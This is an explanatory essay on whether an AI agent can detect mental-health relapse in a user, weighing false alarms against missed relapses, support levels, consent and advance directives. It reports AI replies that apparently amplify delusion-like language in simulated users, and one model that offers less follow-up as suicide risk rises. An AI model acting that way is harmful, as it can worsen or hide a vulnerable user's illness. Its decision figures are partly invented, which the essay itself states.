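Other messages sound like symptoms but have an innocent explanation. Ruth might ask the agent to help her write a speech for a king who believes his court is poisoning him. If she has said it is for the school play, the agent should be able to tell that the speech is fiction, but a classifier given only the speech could flag it as paranoia. People who are becoming unwell may describe real fears as fiction, though, so the agent can't dismiss a fear just because it appears in a story.

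Culture and religion make some experiences harder to judge. A widow who says her husband visits her at night may be describing something her family considers a normal part of grief. Zhu and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy between ethnic groups, but sensitivity varied more between research sites. At 58% of the sites, it differed by more than 10 percentage points from sensitivity at Melbourne, the largest site. The groups at some sites were small, and interviewers may also have asked questions differently. All the transcripts were in English, so they provide limited evidence about users who write in other languages, such as Hindi or Arabic.

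### When the replies change the signs

An agent's replies could affect the mood or beliefs it is trying to monitor. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) cites several writers who have raised concerns about this, including the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard. One suggestion is that long conversations with AI may affect how people attach meaning to ambiguous experiences. For example, if a person wonders why the same car is always parked outside, a friendly discussion of possible reasons might leave them more interested in the car.

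Shimgekar and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They collected posts by 1,166 people who often wrote in Reddit communities about experiences such as hearing voices, paranoia and feeling unreal. A language model used five of each person's posts to imitate their style, then talked to GPT-5 or one of two smaller models for 34 turns. The researchers did the same with people who wrote about subjects such as cooking and engineering. A separate program scored each message from 0 to 1 for how closely its language resembled posts from the first set of communities.

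The scores rose over the conversation for simulated users based on the first group and stayed level or fell for the others. The rise was largest for language about doubting reality and for compulsive reasoning. It was much smaller when the researchers gave the replying model the user's current score so it could adapt.

A language model, not a real person, played the user in these conversations, and it might have exaggerated its character over 34 turns whatever the reply. Several of the Reddit communities were about feeling detached or daydreaming, which are not delusions, so the score partly measures the topic. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claim. The most useful result is that changing the replies changed the simulated user's language, since this comparison doesn't depend on the two groups of users being alike. It suggests that developers should test whether the same happens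 with real people.

Mania could involve a similar loop. If Ruth writes at midnight that she has had three brilliant ideas, an agent that matches her tone will probably respond with enthusiasm and ask to hear more. She may then stay up later and have more ideas. The agent would then observe two warning signs, late messages and new projects, that it had encouraged. A calmer reply might suggest that she write the ideas down and look at them on Saturday, but this could remove the signs from the conversation without changing how she feels.

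An agent's replies can also make a user say less. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026), the model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk. Someone who gets a list of phone numbers and no follow-up question may well stop talking about their suicidal thoughts. The agent's records would then show fewer signs even as the risk rose.

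*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article, argues that people can get worse over days or weeks through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from others, even if every reply looks acceptable. An agent that talks to Ruth until two in the morning is partly why she is short of sleep. It should consider its effect on her sleep before it treats her tiredness, or lack of tiredness, as information about her illness.

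### A study that would answer the question

To find out whether an agent can predict relapse, researchers would have to follow people who have been ill before, starting while they are well. Each person would write a relapse signature and then talk to the agent as usual for a year. The first several weeks would provide a baseline. After that, the system would record a daily prediction of whether the person would relapse within the next month, using only what they had said so far. The researchers would have to choose the model, its instructions and the alert threshold before the study began and keep them unchanged, because an update halfway through would mean testing two different systems.

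Nobody involved in the person's care would see these predictions, because treatment prompted by a correct alert could prevent the relapse and make the alert look false. The agent would still respond to any open crisis as usual. Clinicians who had not read the conversations would interview everyone regularly, including people who said they felt fine, and decide who had relapsed and when. People who stopped writing would stay in the results, since an agent that works only for the most talkative users would miss many relapses.

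Such a study would have to be large. If 500 people took part and a fifth of them relapsed, there would be about 100 relapses. If the agent caught 70 of these, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 61% to 79%. Separate estimates for bipolar disorder, psychosis and recurrent depression would need about 100 relapses in each group.

The researchers could also measure the agent's own influence by randomly assigning people to two groups. One group would talk to the agent and fill in a weekly six-question checklist of their own signs, and the other would only fill in the checklist. If people who talked to the agent slept less or relapsed more often, the agent might be causing some of the signs it was supposed to detect. The researchers could also compare the agent's predictions with those from the checklist. If a year of conversations predicted relapse no better than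 the checklist, the agent could ask Ruth the six questions and stop searching everything else she tells it for symptoms.

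## What do false alarms and missed relapses cost the user?

False alarms can frighten people and lead to treatment they don't need. Someone whose relapse is missed can lose their job or savings, and sometimes their life. Most of the evidence about false alarms comes from asking people what they fear would happen. The losses that follow a relapse are easier to observe, but it is hard to tell how many an earlier alert would have prevented.

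### Harms that researchers have counted

In the trial of EMPOWER, a phone programme that asked people daily questions, Gumley and colleagues counted 13 adverse events related to the app, affecting 11 of the 42 people in the EMPOWER group. The one serious event was a hospital admission, which happened partly because the person felt overwhelmed when the app was set up. A false alarm can't have caused the admission, because the app needed four weeks of answers before it could send a check-in prompt. The researchers attributed none of the adverse events to the algorithm behind the prompts. The trial is therefore better evidence that monitoring can upset people than that false alarms do.

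In the EMPOWER group, 45% of people had at least one adverse event of any kind, compared with 32% in usual care. But the usual care group, although smaller, had 15 serious adverse events, compared with 11 in the EMPOWER group. People in the EMPOWER group also had more chances to mention minor problems because peer support workers called them regularly.

People who had a bad time may also be missing from the interviews about the programme. Allan, Beedie and colleagues (2023), in *Using EMPOWER in daily life*, interviewed 16 of the 42 participants. These 16 had used the app on an average of 219 days, compared with 79 for the other 26. Trial staff also sometimes avoided inviting people who were very distressed, because they thought an interview would be a burden.

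Another trial suggests that learning more about an illness can be upsetting. Cunningham Owens and Carroll, in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of a Brief Interventional Package for Schizophrenic Out-Patients*, assigned 114 people leaving hospital to a simple educational programme or standard care. The programme improved people's insight and attitudes to treatment, but suicidal thoughts increased. The trial didn't involve alerts, so it can't show what a false alarm would do. But an agent that often reminds someone of their illness shouldn't assume greater awareness is always good for them.

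### Can fear of relapse cause a relapse?

Gumley's group has proposed that fear of relapse can make a relapse more likely. *Fear of relapse in schizophrenia* (Zukowska, Allan and colleagues, 2022) describes this theory, called the cognitive interpersonal model. An earlier episode may have been terrifying because of both the psychosis and the treatment. In this model, when something brings back memories of that episode, the person feels anxious and ashamed, and tries to protect themselves.

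According to *Staying well after psychosis* (2007), they may do this in two conflicting ways. They may become watchful, which can mean treating a small change as a catastrophe and quickly seeing other people as a threat, or they may avoid the subject and put off asking for help.

Suppose a man who once spent two months in hospital sleeps badly for three nights because his neighbours have a new baby, and his agent tells him that he may be relapsing. If he becomes watchful, he may lie awake checking his thoughts and grow more suspicious, and both lost sleep and suspicion are early warning signs. If he avoids the subject, he may stop seeing friends and cancel his appointment, which would delay treatment if he did become ill. One patient in the studies that Zukowska and colleagues reviewed had stopped going out partly because the last episode had happened in public.

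The main evidence that fear of relapse predicts relapse comes from a 2015 trial by Gumley's group, with 168 people prone to relapse. Participants who were more afraid were more likely to relapse, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. But fear may have been a sign of the relapse rather than a cause. The questionnaire used to measure it, the Fear of Recurrence Scale, also covers intrusive thoughts and heightened awareness, which can be early signs of psychosis. People who have been very ill before also have more reason to be afraid and may be more likely to relapse anyway.

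Fear of relapse also tends to accompany depression, with a correlation of 0.51 in the 2015 trial (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). A smaller study of people with persecutory delusions found a correlation of 0.48 between fear of going mad and suicidal thoughts. The researchers measured both at the same time, so either could have led to the other, or something else could have caused both.

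EMPOWER tested one part of the theory, that daily monitoring generally makes people more afraid. After a year, fear was about half a standard deviation lower in the EMPOWER group than in usual care, though the estimate is imprecise and may leave out some of the people who found the app most upsetting.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but it doesn't refute the model. The team designed EMPOWER around the model, so the app presented most changes as normal ups and downs, and a person phoned after a large one. The result also doesn't confirm that fear causes relapse. Fewer people in the EMPOWER group relapsed, and the group may have been less afraid because more of its members stayed well. An agent that sent the same man a warning at midnight, with nobody for him to talk to, could have a very different effect.

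Nearly all of this research concerns schizophrenia, but Zukowska and colleagues cite one study that found only slightly more fear of relapse in people recovering from psychosis than in those recovering from other mental health problems. An agent should therefore be just as careful about how it raises a possible relapse with someone who has had depression.

### What people with psychosis fear from alerts

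In 2022 and 2023, the CONNECT team interviewed 58 people with psychosis in six areas of the UK. Their average age was 39, about a third were from ethnic minority groups, and only three gave bipolar disorder as their main diagnosis. The interviewers described a system that would use questionnaires, a phone and a watch to predict relapse, and asked what people thought of it. Nobody had used the system, so the interviews show what people feared and wanted, but not how often what they feared or hoped for would happen.

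In *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, 2025), 43 of the 58 participants mentioned possible privacy concerns. Seven objected strongly, and one compared the system to wearing a wire, but 25 had few privacy concerns for themselves. Location tracking made 20 people uneasy, including some who otherwise accepted the system. They pointed out that location and phone records could reveal drug use, an affair or an abusive partner to a clinician.

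Some also expected to change their behaviour because someone was watching. A person who worked from home and preferred a quiet evening might go out just to look well. This would take away some of their freedom and make the data less useful, because the system could record a healthy routine while the person was becoming ill.

An agent that only reads messages wouldn't have Ruth's location, but the messages might include things she had told nobody else. If the agent sent her nurse a transcript to explain an alert, it could disclose far more than a map of her week would, so it could send one sentence about her sleep instead.

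The second paper from these interviews, by Eisner and colleagues, covers the alerts. Some participants feared that an incorrect warning would make someone expect a relapse and that the stress would help bring it on, a feedback loop much like the one in Gumley's model. Others expected to feel blamed for something they hadn't done, or feared that clinicians would increase their medication or force them into hospital.

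One participant had already experienced something similar without any algorithm. Their mother misunderstood what was happening and rang the care team, and three people were soon waiting to detain the participant under mental health law. The hospital let the participant leave only after the mother wrote to explain her mistake. This is a single account, but it shows that a false alarm can do serious harm when the people who receive it have the power to detain someone.

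Participants also thought that repeated false alarms would make both patients and clinicians ignore the system. One had already stopped checking a smartwatch's stress readings because they were so often wrong. Allan and colleagues describe a related problem in ordinary care, where people may stop reporting their early warning signs if staff overreact to normal ups and downs. After enough false alarms, Ruth could therefore start ignoring the agent and stop reporting the signs it needs to detect a real relapse.

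Incorrect alerts can also outlast the conversation that produced them. One participant would agree to use the system only if it didn't keep incorrect information long-term. If an incorrect alert stays uncorrected in someone's health record, a clinician who reads it years later might believe it over the patient.

Many participants weren't especially worried about false alarms. If an alert led a nurse to ring and ask how they were, they could say they were fine. Some would welcome even an incorrect alert as a reason to pay more attention to their health. One person who was relaxed about false alarms also recognised that the computer might be right and they might be wrong, so a phone call wouldn't always settle whether an alert was false.

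### Who should see an alert?

Participants disagreed about who should see an alert. Many wanted to receive it themselves, and some thought this would particularly help people who live alone or become ill suddenly. Others wanted it to go first to a clinician or someone else they trusted, who could decide whether and how to tell them. One man said an alert at the wrong moment might make him switch his phone off, which would stop the system from collecting data.

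More people were willing than unwilling to share alerts with their clinical team, although many worried about how the team would respond. Their willingness depended heavily on whether they trusted the people involved. One participant, who had been under two teams, expected the system to be useful with the first but to lead to hospital admission with the second. Several suggested that a separate team check the alerts, because their own clinicians might not know how to interpret the data.

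Participants also feared that nobody would respond to an alert. One expected overworked staff to leave people waiting for days, and another said they would feel rejected if an alert brought no extra support. Even a correct alert can therefore hurt someone if they learn from it that they need help and none comes.

Participants insisted that families should see alerts only with the person's consent. Even then, the best relative to alert might not be the one the person is emotionally closest to. One husband worried that messages about his low mood or suicidal thoughts would frighten his wife. Another participant's family lived too far away to visit, so an alert could make them panic, whereas a relative nearby could come round and see that the alert was a mistake.

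Almost everyone agreed that people should be free to refuse the system without losing any care. Eisner and colleagues also suggest that people could write down in advance what should happen after an alert. Ruth has partly done this by naming her sister and nurse in her plan, but she should still decide which alerts each of them may see.

An agent can't detain anyone or prescribe medication, so some of the worst fears in these interviews would not apply to it unless it contacted someone who could.

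### Why the response matters

A false alarm can do Ruth very little harm or a lot, depending on what the agent does next. Suppose it mistakes her late nights in the week of the school play for a warning sign. The table compares some possible responses. The harms listed are judgements based on the interviews and Ruth's situation, and no study has compared them directly.

| Response to the false alarm | What it could cost Ruth | Could she put it right? |
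|---|---|---|
| The agent asks whether she felt tired in the morning | A moment's irritation | Yes, by answering |
| It returns to daily check-ins | Time, and some confidence in managing alone | Yes, by asking it to stop |
| It tells her that she is relapsing | Fear and perhaps another bad night | Partly, once she has been well for a few days |
| It messages her sister | An argument, a worried sister and a loss of privacy | Partly, but her sister can't forget the message |
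| It alerts her nurse | An unnecessary appointment, and possibly medication with side effects | Usually, if the nurse talks to her before acting |
| It calls an emergency service | Strangers at her door, and possibly time in hospital | Perhaps not without someone else's help |

A question also gives the agent more information before it does anything more serious. The earlier example with a 1.7% monthly relapse rate had about 12 correct alerts and 354 false ones. Suppose the answers to a question about tiredness ruled out nine in ten of the false alerts and wrongly ruled out one in ten of the correct ones. About 11 correct alerts and 35 false ones would remain, raising the share that were correct from 3% to about 23%. These error rates are invented, but they show how one quick question could spare many people a call to their nurse.

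The wording matters too. A participant in the CONNECT interviews suggested a message should mention "signs of relapse" instead of telling someone they are relapsing, and then offer something that might help. For Ruth, the agent could ask about her sleep and remind her to leave her phone in the kitchen.

Even the mildest response becomes a burden if the agent repeats it too often. Ruth could answer one question about tiredness without much thought, but a question every morning would keep reminding her of her illness. She might also start to doubt her own judgement of how she feels.

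A less obvious harm of returning to full support is that it may keep Ruth from learning that she can manage without it. Suppose the agent has a 36% chance of raising a false alarm each month and restores full support for three months each time. If the months are independent, Ruth has only a 26% chance of getting through those three months without another false alarm, so the agent could rarely start fading its support again. If the monthly chance of a false alarm were 7%, her chance of getting through them would be 80%.

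Ruth could also wrongly conclude that the agent is keeping her well, because she gets more support after each false alarm and doesn't relapse. Her friends might have given her the same help, or she might have needed none.

### What a missed relapse costs

Some participants in the CONNECT interviews thought missed relapses were worse than false alarms. A person can correct a false alarm by talking to someone, whereas a missed relapse may get worse until they no longer want help. But an alert wouldn't have prevented every relapse, so some of the harm from missed relapses would have happened anyway.

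The German trial by Pietzcker and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large that part might be. Restarting medication at early warning signs prevented about 22% of relapses compared with waiting for a relapse. If the same were true elsewhere, an alert would have prevented roughly one in five of the relapses that an agent missed. It might also have made some of the others shorter or milder. The figure could be quite different for someone who was still taking medication or who had bipolar disorder.

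#### Psychosis

People who relapse often return to hospital. According to *The ILIA study*, a 2025 protocol for a trial of relapse monitoring, almost 40% of people with schizophrenia are readmitted within a year of leaving hospital. The figure is 28% for schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of mania or depression. People who have just left hospital are at high risk, so the rates are probably lower for most of an agent's users.

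An admission can also make the next relapse harder to treat. *Understanding Implementation of a Digital Self-Monitoring Intervention for Relapse Prevention in Psychosis* cites research in which people with more hospital admissions had worse relationships with staff. Staff trying to help early in a relapse also struggled to reach people who had come to mistrust them. If a missed relapse ends in a forced admission, the person may be less willing to ring the nurse next time.

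People who relapse more often are also more likely to be unemployed, feel hopeless and have a poorer quality of life. Relapse probably causes some of this, since few people can keep working through an acute psychotic episode. But losing a job can also put someone under enough stress to become ill, and a more severe illness can make both relapse and unemployment more likely.

It is less clear whether relapses make the illness itself harder to treat. Wang and colleagues write that repeated relapses may lead to treatment resistance and problems with thinking, but *The ILIA study* describes the evidence on disease progression and treatment resistance as mixed. People whose illness responds poorly to medication are likely to relapse more often, so the poor response may have come first. An agent shouldn't tell someone that every relapse will do lasting damage, because the claim is uncertain and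 could frighten them badly.

Wang and colleagues also report that 4.9% of people with schizophrenia eventually die by suicide. Relapse is associated with a higher risk of suicide, but 4.9% is a lifetime figure for everyone with the diagnosis, not the chance of dying after a missed relapse.

Families suffer too. In one of the studies Zukowska and colleagues reviewed, a relative was too upset to work for about a week after a mental health team took the patient away. Other relatives described losing the hope they had slowly built up while the person was getting better.

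#### Mania

Mania can do a lot of damage while the person feels wonderful. Under Ruth's plan, she gives her sister her bank card at the danger level. If the agent misses the signs, Ruth might still have the card when she decides to rent a studio and order equipment for a new project. Her mood may return to normal in a few weeks, but she could be repaying the debt for years.

Ruth might also damage relationships that would help her recover. Her old colleagues may stop answering after repeated midnight messages, and her head teacher may be less understanding if she shouts at a parent than if she had taken sick leave the week before. An early alert could give her time to cancel her commitments while she still agrees that she is ill.

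If the agent misses the signs in the few weeks before Ruth loses insight, she may refuse to ring the nurse even if the agent detects the mania later. Someone else might then have to get her treated against her wishes.

Some debts and arguments around the time of a manic episode may have contributed to it rather than resulted from it. Money worries can keep someone awake, and a serious row can be one of the stresses that come before an episode. If Ruth's agent treated every problem as damage from mania, it could overlook a contributing cause.

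#### Depression

A missed depressive episode may do harm more slowly. Ruth might stop going to choir, fall behind with her marking and start calling in sick. By the time her school takes action, she may have lost touch with the friends who could have helped her. Unemployment and depression can each lead to the other, so her absences wouldn't prove that depression had caused all her problems at work.

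Suicide is the most serious risk, and an agent can't rely on a relapse signature to detect it. A person can have suicidal thoughts without first missing choir or waking at four in the morning. An agent should never conclude that Ruth is safe because she shows none of the warning signs on her list.

### False reassurance

When an agent raises no alert, its user may conclude that they are well. One participant in the CONNECT interviews worried that missed relapses would create "a false sense of security". Another, who heard voices that disliked her talking about her mental health, thought a missed relapse would reinforce what they were saying.

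The pooled accuracy figures indicate roughly how much the lack of an alert should reassure the user. In the earlier group where 10% relapse each month, 605 of every 1,000 people would have no alert, and 29 of those 605 would relapse. Their risk would be about 4.8%, roughly half the original 10%. This is useful information, but Ruth would be wrong to skip her own weekly check because of it.

An agent could easily make this mistake worse in conversation. If Ruth asked whether she seemed all right, a friendly "You sound great!" could be particularly harmful early in mania, when she would sound energetic and happy. It would be more accurate to tell her that she hasn't mentioned any of the signs on her list. The agent could then ask about the signs it can't observe.

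Fading can make a missed sign more harmful. If the agent counts every week without an alert as evidence that Ruth is managing well, it will include the week in which it missed her first sign. It may then move from weekly to monthly conversations just as she starts to need more help, and treat the continued lack of alerts as further evidence that she is managing well.

People around Ruth may also become less watchful. A missed relapse could then leave her worse off than having no app, although one CONNECT participant thought they would be no worse off. Suppose that Ruth's sister would notice 80% of her relapses and the agent would detect 71%. If both kept watching and their mistakes were unrelated, they would together miss about 6%. But if her sister stopped watching because she trusted the agent, 29% would go unnoticed, compared with 20% if her sister watched without the agent.

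## When should an agent resume, sustain or keep reducing support?

An agent should resume support when relapse is likely enough that the risk of doing nothing outweighs the downside of stepping in needlessly. A small chance of relapse justifies a quick question about sleep, but the chance should be much higher before the agent contacts a relative. Steady support is most justified for someone whose risk stays high even when no warning signs appear.

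### How likely does a relapse have to be?

Suppose that acting before a real relapse brings a benefit B, while acting when no relapse is coming has a cost C. If the chance of relapse is p, acting brings an average benefit of p × B and an average cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger than the cost when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

B measures how much better it is to act than to wait, so it has to account for relapses that happen even when the agent acts. For example, if a relapse does 500 points of harm and acting early prevents one in five, B is 100, which is the value used in the table. The point values are invented, and Ruth might choose very different ones.

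| Response to an alert | Cost if no relapse is coming (C) | Worth doing if the chance of relapse is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether she felt tired in the morning | 1 | about 1% |
| Restore daily check-ins for a month | 5 | about 5% |
| Message her sister | 20 | about 17% |
| Ask her nurse to ring her | 40 | about 29% |

The rule doesn't cover emergencies. If Ruth says she wants to die, the agent should respond to that at once, regardless of how likely a relapse is.

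Few people could put a number on how bad a needless message to their sister would be. Ruth could more easily say how many needless messages she would accept for each one that came before a real relapse, and that number is B ÷ C. If she would accept five, one message in six has to come before a real relapse, which gives the same 17%.

The table makes asking about tiredness look better than it is, because it uses the same B for every response. Asking prevents mania only if it leads to something else, such as a call to the nurse. If B were only 50 for asking, the chance of mania would have to be at least about 2% before the agent should ask.

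People would also weigh missed relapses against false alarms differently. When Eisner and colleagues interviewed people with psychosis, one said they would only go to their clinical team for help if they were very unwell, and wanted the system to have a higher threshold for passing anything on. Another thought that even an inaccurate alert could be useful, so no single threshold would suit them both. Because some participants feared missed relapses more than false alarms, the researchers suggest that developers might favour sensitivity over specificity, as long as they tell users about the trade-off.

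### Asking before doing anything else

In the earlier example, where 1.7% of people relapse each month, only 12 of 366 alerts were correct, or about 3%. That accuracy is high enough to justify asking the question, but not any of the other responses in the table.

Ruth's answer is then a second test. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. She would give a worrying answer after about 10 of the 12 correct alerts and 71 of the 354 false ones, so the chance of relapse after a worrying answer would be about 12%. The agent could restore daily check-ins, but it shouldn't message her sister yet.

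If the specificity were 90%, about 35 false alerts would remain and the chance would be about 21%, high enough to justify a message to her sister. After a reassuring answer, the chance would be under 1% in both cases, so the agent could keep reducing its support.

These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, which may not be true. In the week of the school play, excitement could both shorten Ruth's nights and leave her feeling fine in the morning. The question would then fail on the same days as the alert, and the chance of relapse would stay close to 3% whatever she said. The agent could ask about something that rehearsals wouldn't explain, such as whether colours look brighter.

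Ruth's answers will also become less reliable as she loses insight. If she has three alerts in a fortnight and gives a cheerful explanation for each, the agent should give the third explanation less weight than the first.

### Comparing three designs

An agent could gradually withdraw all support and resume it when warning signs appear. It could keep a minimum level of support, such as a short weekly check, and add more when signs appear. Or it could sustain full support throughout.

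The next table compares some simple policies over 1,000 person-months. A policy gains 100 points for each relapse where the agent gives extra support, and loses 5 points for each needless month of support and 1 for each needless question. When the agent asks Ruth first, her answers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Policy | Score if 1.7% relapse each month | Score if 10% relapse each month |
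|---|---|---|
| Keep reducing support whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| Restore support after every alert | −570 | 5,480 |
| Ask first, and restore support only after a worrying answer | 430 | 5,190 |
| Sustain full support | −3,215 | 5,500 |

In the lower-risk group, restoring support after every alert does more harm than good, but asking first produces a small gain. In the higher-risk group, sustaining support and restoring it after every alert score almost the same. People in that group without an alert still have nearly a 5% chance of relapse in the month, so the benefit of supporting them too roughly equals the drawbacks.

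These scores depend heavily on the invented numbers. If a needless month of full support subtracted 12 points instead of 5, sustaining support would do more harm than good in both groups. The scores also rest on the assumption that restored support helps as much as support that never stopped, which the medication trials give some reason to doubt. If it helped only half as much, asking first would do slightly more harm than good in the lower-risk group, and in the other group it would have less than half the benefit of sustaining support. If an agent's support doesn't prevent or soften relapses at all, none of these policies is justified as protection against relapse.

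#### Fading completely and resuming on signs

Autonomy is the best argument for this design. Ruth may not want software to keep asking about an illness she hasn't had for two years. If the agent leaves her alone, she has her evenings free and may find that ringing a friend helps her calm down after a bad day. The design makes most sense for someone at low risk who lives with people likely to notice a change.

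However, both policies in the table that respond to alerts work only if the agent still receives information about the signs. Once Ruth stops talking to it, that happens only if she comes back or has agreed to share data from a device. Without device data, she would have to notice her own relapse and remember to tell the agent, and by then she could probably ring the nurse herself.

#### Sustaining a minimum and adding support on signs

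For Ruth, the minimum might be a weekly check of six questions from her own list, which would take about two minutes. Between checks, she would talk to the agent only if she wanted to.

Under the rule, a question with a burden of 1 point is worth asking once a month even without an alert, because the monthly risk of 1.7% is above 1%. Asking every week would bring the burden to about 4 points a month, which is too much at that level of risk. But Ruth already goes through her list every week as part of her plan, so if the agent's question replaces a paper checklist, it may add almost no burden.

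The EMPOWER trial came closest to this design, since people kept their regular calls and got more help after an alert. Gumley and colleagues estimated that EMPOWER cost an extra £3,041 for each additional year of life in full health, below NICE's £20,000 threshold for good value. The estimate comes from a feasibility trial, so it could change a lot in a larger one. It is also for a service that included peer workers and clinical staff, whom an agent working alone wouldn't have.

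Some people would find even a brief weekly check intrusive. Ruth should be able to pause it for a holiday or end it for good, and the agent shouldn't treat her request as a symptom.

#### Sustaining full support

Steady support doesn't depend on anyone detecting warning signs. This matters for people who relapse within days or lose insight early, because an alert may come too late for them. Steady support also suits people who have residual symptoms or nobody else to talk to. The trials of continued therapy for depression provide some evidence for this approach.

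The main objection is that the user may come to depend on the agent. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The estimate covers all users, so the share could be much higher among people who talk to an agent every evening because they are struggling. It also can't show whether people lost friends because of the attachment or became attached because they had no friends.

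An agent that sustains support can try to limit this by encouraging people to see their friends. OpenAI trains its models to encourage contact with other people when someone seems too attached to the model. In its own automated tests of difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 followed this guidance 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. But these tests score the replies and don't measure whether anyone saw more of their friends.

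For someone like Ruth, who has had several episodes and has good support from other people, a minimum level of support from the agent is probably the best starting point. It tracks her warning signs and takes little of her time. Someone who has just left hospital and lives alone may need full support for several months before the agent starts to reduce it.

### What should resumed support contain?

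When an agent resumes support, it needs to find out what has changed, help the person take the next step in their plan and, if the plan calls for it, make sure that someone else knows. More conversation alone isn't enough. Some participants in the interviews by Eisner and colleagues wanted an alert to come with something to do. One suggested asking whether the person wanted to brush their teeth or eat something. Small tasks like these may be more manageable on a bad day than a list of coping strategies.

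In early mania, long or late conversations could make things worse by reducing Ruth's sleep and encouraging new projects. No trial has tested how an agent should talk to someone in this state, but her own plan is to drop evening commitments and leave her phone in the kitchen, so an agent that offered her extra support at night would be working against it.

A better response would be a five-minute check at breakfast. The agent could ask Ruth how long she slept and whether she felt tired, then ask which of tonight's commitments she could cancel. Ruth could also set a closing time, perhaps nine in the evening, after which the agent would keep its replies short and calm. It would still respond fully if she mentioned suicide or another danger, because someone in crisis should not find the app closed.

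When Ruth is depressed, she may need more contact during the day because she tends to withdraw. The agent could remind her about the Saturday walk and help her write a two-line message to the friend who goes with her. It should keep these conversations brief to avoid encouraging rumination.

When the warning signs suggest psychosis, the agent should ask about the situation without confirming a frightening belief or arguing about it at length. OpenAI has published an example reply to a person who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In it, the assistant acknowledges the fear, says that no aircraft can do this, gives some steps for calming down and suggests talking to a professional or someone they trust. The assistant then offers to keep talking and asks which part is most frightening.

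That last question might help a frightened person stay in touch until someone arrives. But it also invites them to describe the belief in more detail, and at two in the morning it could keep them awake. The agent might do better to end by asking whom they can ring now and helping them do it.

Extra support should also have an end date, or the agent may never reduce it again. Ruth's plan could continue daily check-ins for two weeks after the signs have gone, then weekly check-ins for at least three months.

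### Who sets the rule?

Ruth should set the rule while she is well, ideally with her nurse. They already have a list of signs and actions, and would add what the agent may remember, whom it may contact and how sure it has to be before doing so. Ruth should be able to read, correct and delete everything the agent has stored about her illness.

The agent needs separate consent to share what it remembers. Ruth might be happy for it to remember how she has been sleeping but not want it to tell anyone else. Eisner and colleagues recommend that people choose at the start whether alerts come to them directly or through someone else, and review that choice regularly. They also recommend that any relative who will receive alerts first learns how accurate they are and how to respond. Otherwise, Ruth's sister might take the first alert as proof that Ruth is ill.

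Consent also has to be safe to refuse. Some participants feared that clinicians would label them uncooperative if they kept their alerts private.

#### What advance directives can add

An advance directive is a statement that someone makes while well about the care they want during a future episode. A self-binding directive also asks clinicians to provide treatment even if the person refuses it at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas for release.

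The journal article *Self-binding directives for mental health treatment* gives two main arguments for these documents: that they extend people's control over their own lives, and that they allow treatment to start before an episode has done its worst damage.

Many people with bipolar disorder seem to agree. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a UK survey in which 77% of 932 people with the diagnosis thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, and studied the reasons that 565 of them gave. Of these 565, 82% were in favour, 12% were against and the rest were unsure. Nearly nine in ten supporters said illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Some supporters had experienced compulsory treatment, with 36% reporting at least one detention, compared with 25% of opponents.

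These percentages probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder in general. The survey went to a charity's mailing list, and only about 6% of the people on it completed a questionnaire. Most of the 565 respondents were white British women, and many had a degree. They also read, at the start of the question, that some people think self-binding statements are a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement.

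The opponents raised problems that would also apply to an agent. Some worried that a plan would be out of date by the time anyone used it. Others said that their thoughts during an episode are still valid. One person felt happy and productive when manic, and considered their depressions far more destructive. Another wrote that even when "mad" they were still human and had the right to make bad decisions. If Ruth felt this way about her manias, her plan should differ from one her nurse would write.

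The survey covered plans for care and didn't mention chatbots, so its results can't settle whether an agent should overrule anyone. Most respondents also seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once they could no longer make sound decisions about treatment. Early warning signs appear before that point, so an agent that acts on them will usually be dealing with someone who can still make those decisions. At Ruth's warning level, her current wishes should take priority over what she wrote last year.

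#### If Ruth cancels the plan during an episode

Suppose Ruth writes at one in the morning that her sister is jealous of her new project, and tells the agent to remove her sister from the plan. She could be manic, or she could be well and angry after a real argument. A clinician could talk to her and assess whether she can make this decision, but an agent has no reliable way to make that assessment and no legal authority to act on it.

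The agent should therefore remove Ruth's sister straight away. It should tell Ruth exactly what will change, remind her once of why she included her sister, and suggest that they look at the plan again in the daytime. If it kept messaging her sister because it had decided that Ruth was ill, it might be ignoring the wishes of someone who was well, and Ruth would have good reason not to trust it again.

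Mania could lead Ruth to remove the contact best placed to help her. She could reduce this risk in advance by choosing a 48-hour delay before any change to her contacts takes effect. The delay would give her time to sleep and reconsider, but the agent would keep sharing information with someone she no longer wanted involved. The delay should therefore be optional, and the agent should drop it if Ruth says the contact frightens or threatens her.

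Ruth is also protected because her nurse, her family doctor and the crisis team have their own copies of the plan. If her sister has a copy too, she can still notice that Ruth is talking over everyone and ring the nurse, even if Ruth has stopped the agent from contacting her. This is a good reason not to keep the only copy of a relapse plan in an app.

The strongest opponents of self-binding directives object to clinicians ever overruling patients. Gergel and colleagues note that a United Nations committee on disability rights has called for an end to involuntary treatment, while supporting everyone's right to plan ahead. A plan for an agent can respect both positions if it helps Ruth carry out her own decisions and leaves any compulsory treatment to the people and courts legally responsible for it.

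### What do current products do?

Large AI companies have built some parts a relapse plan would need, but mostly for suicide risk. In October 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT would remind people to take breaks during long sessions. It also began moving sensitive conversations to models it considered safer, and expanded access to crisis lines.

A break reminder could help Ruth if she had been talking for three hours. It might not help with six short conversations between midnight and four unless the system also checked the time of day. Moving her to a safer model could improve the reply, but if that model didn't receive her plan, it would have less information about what her brighter colours mean.

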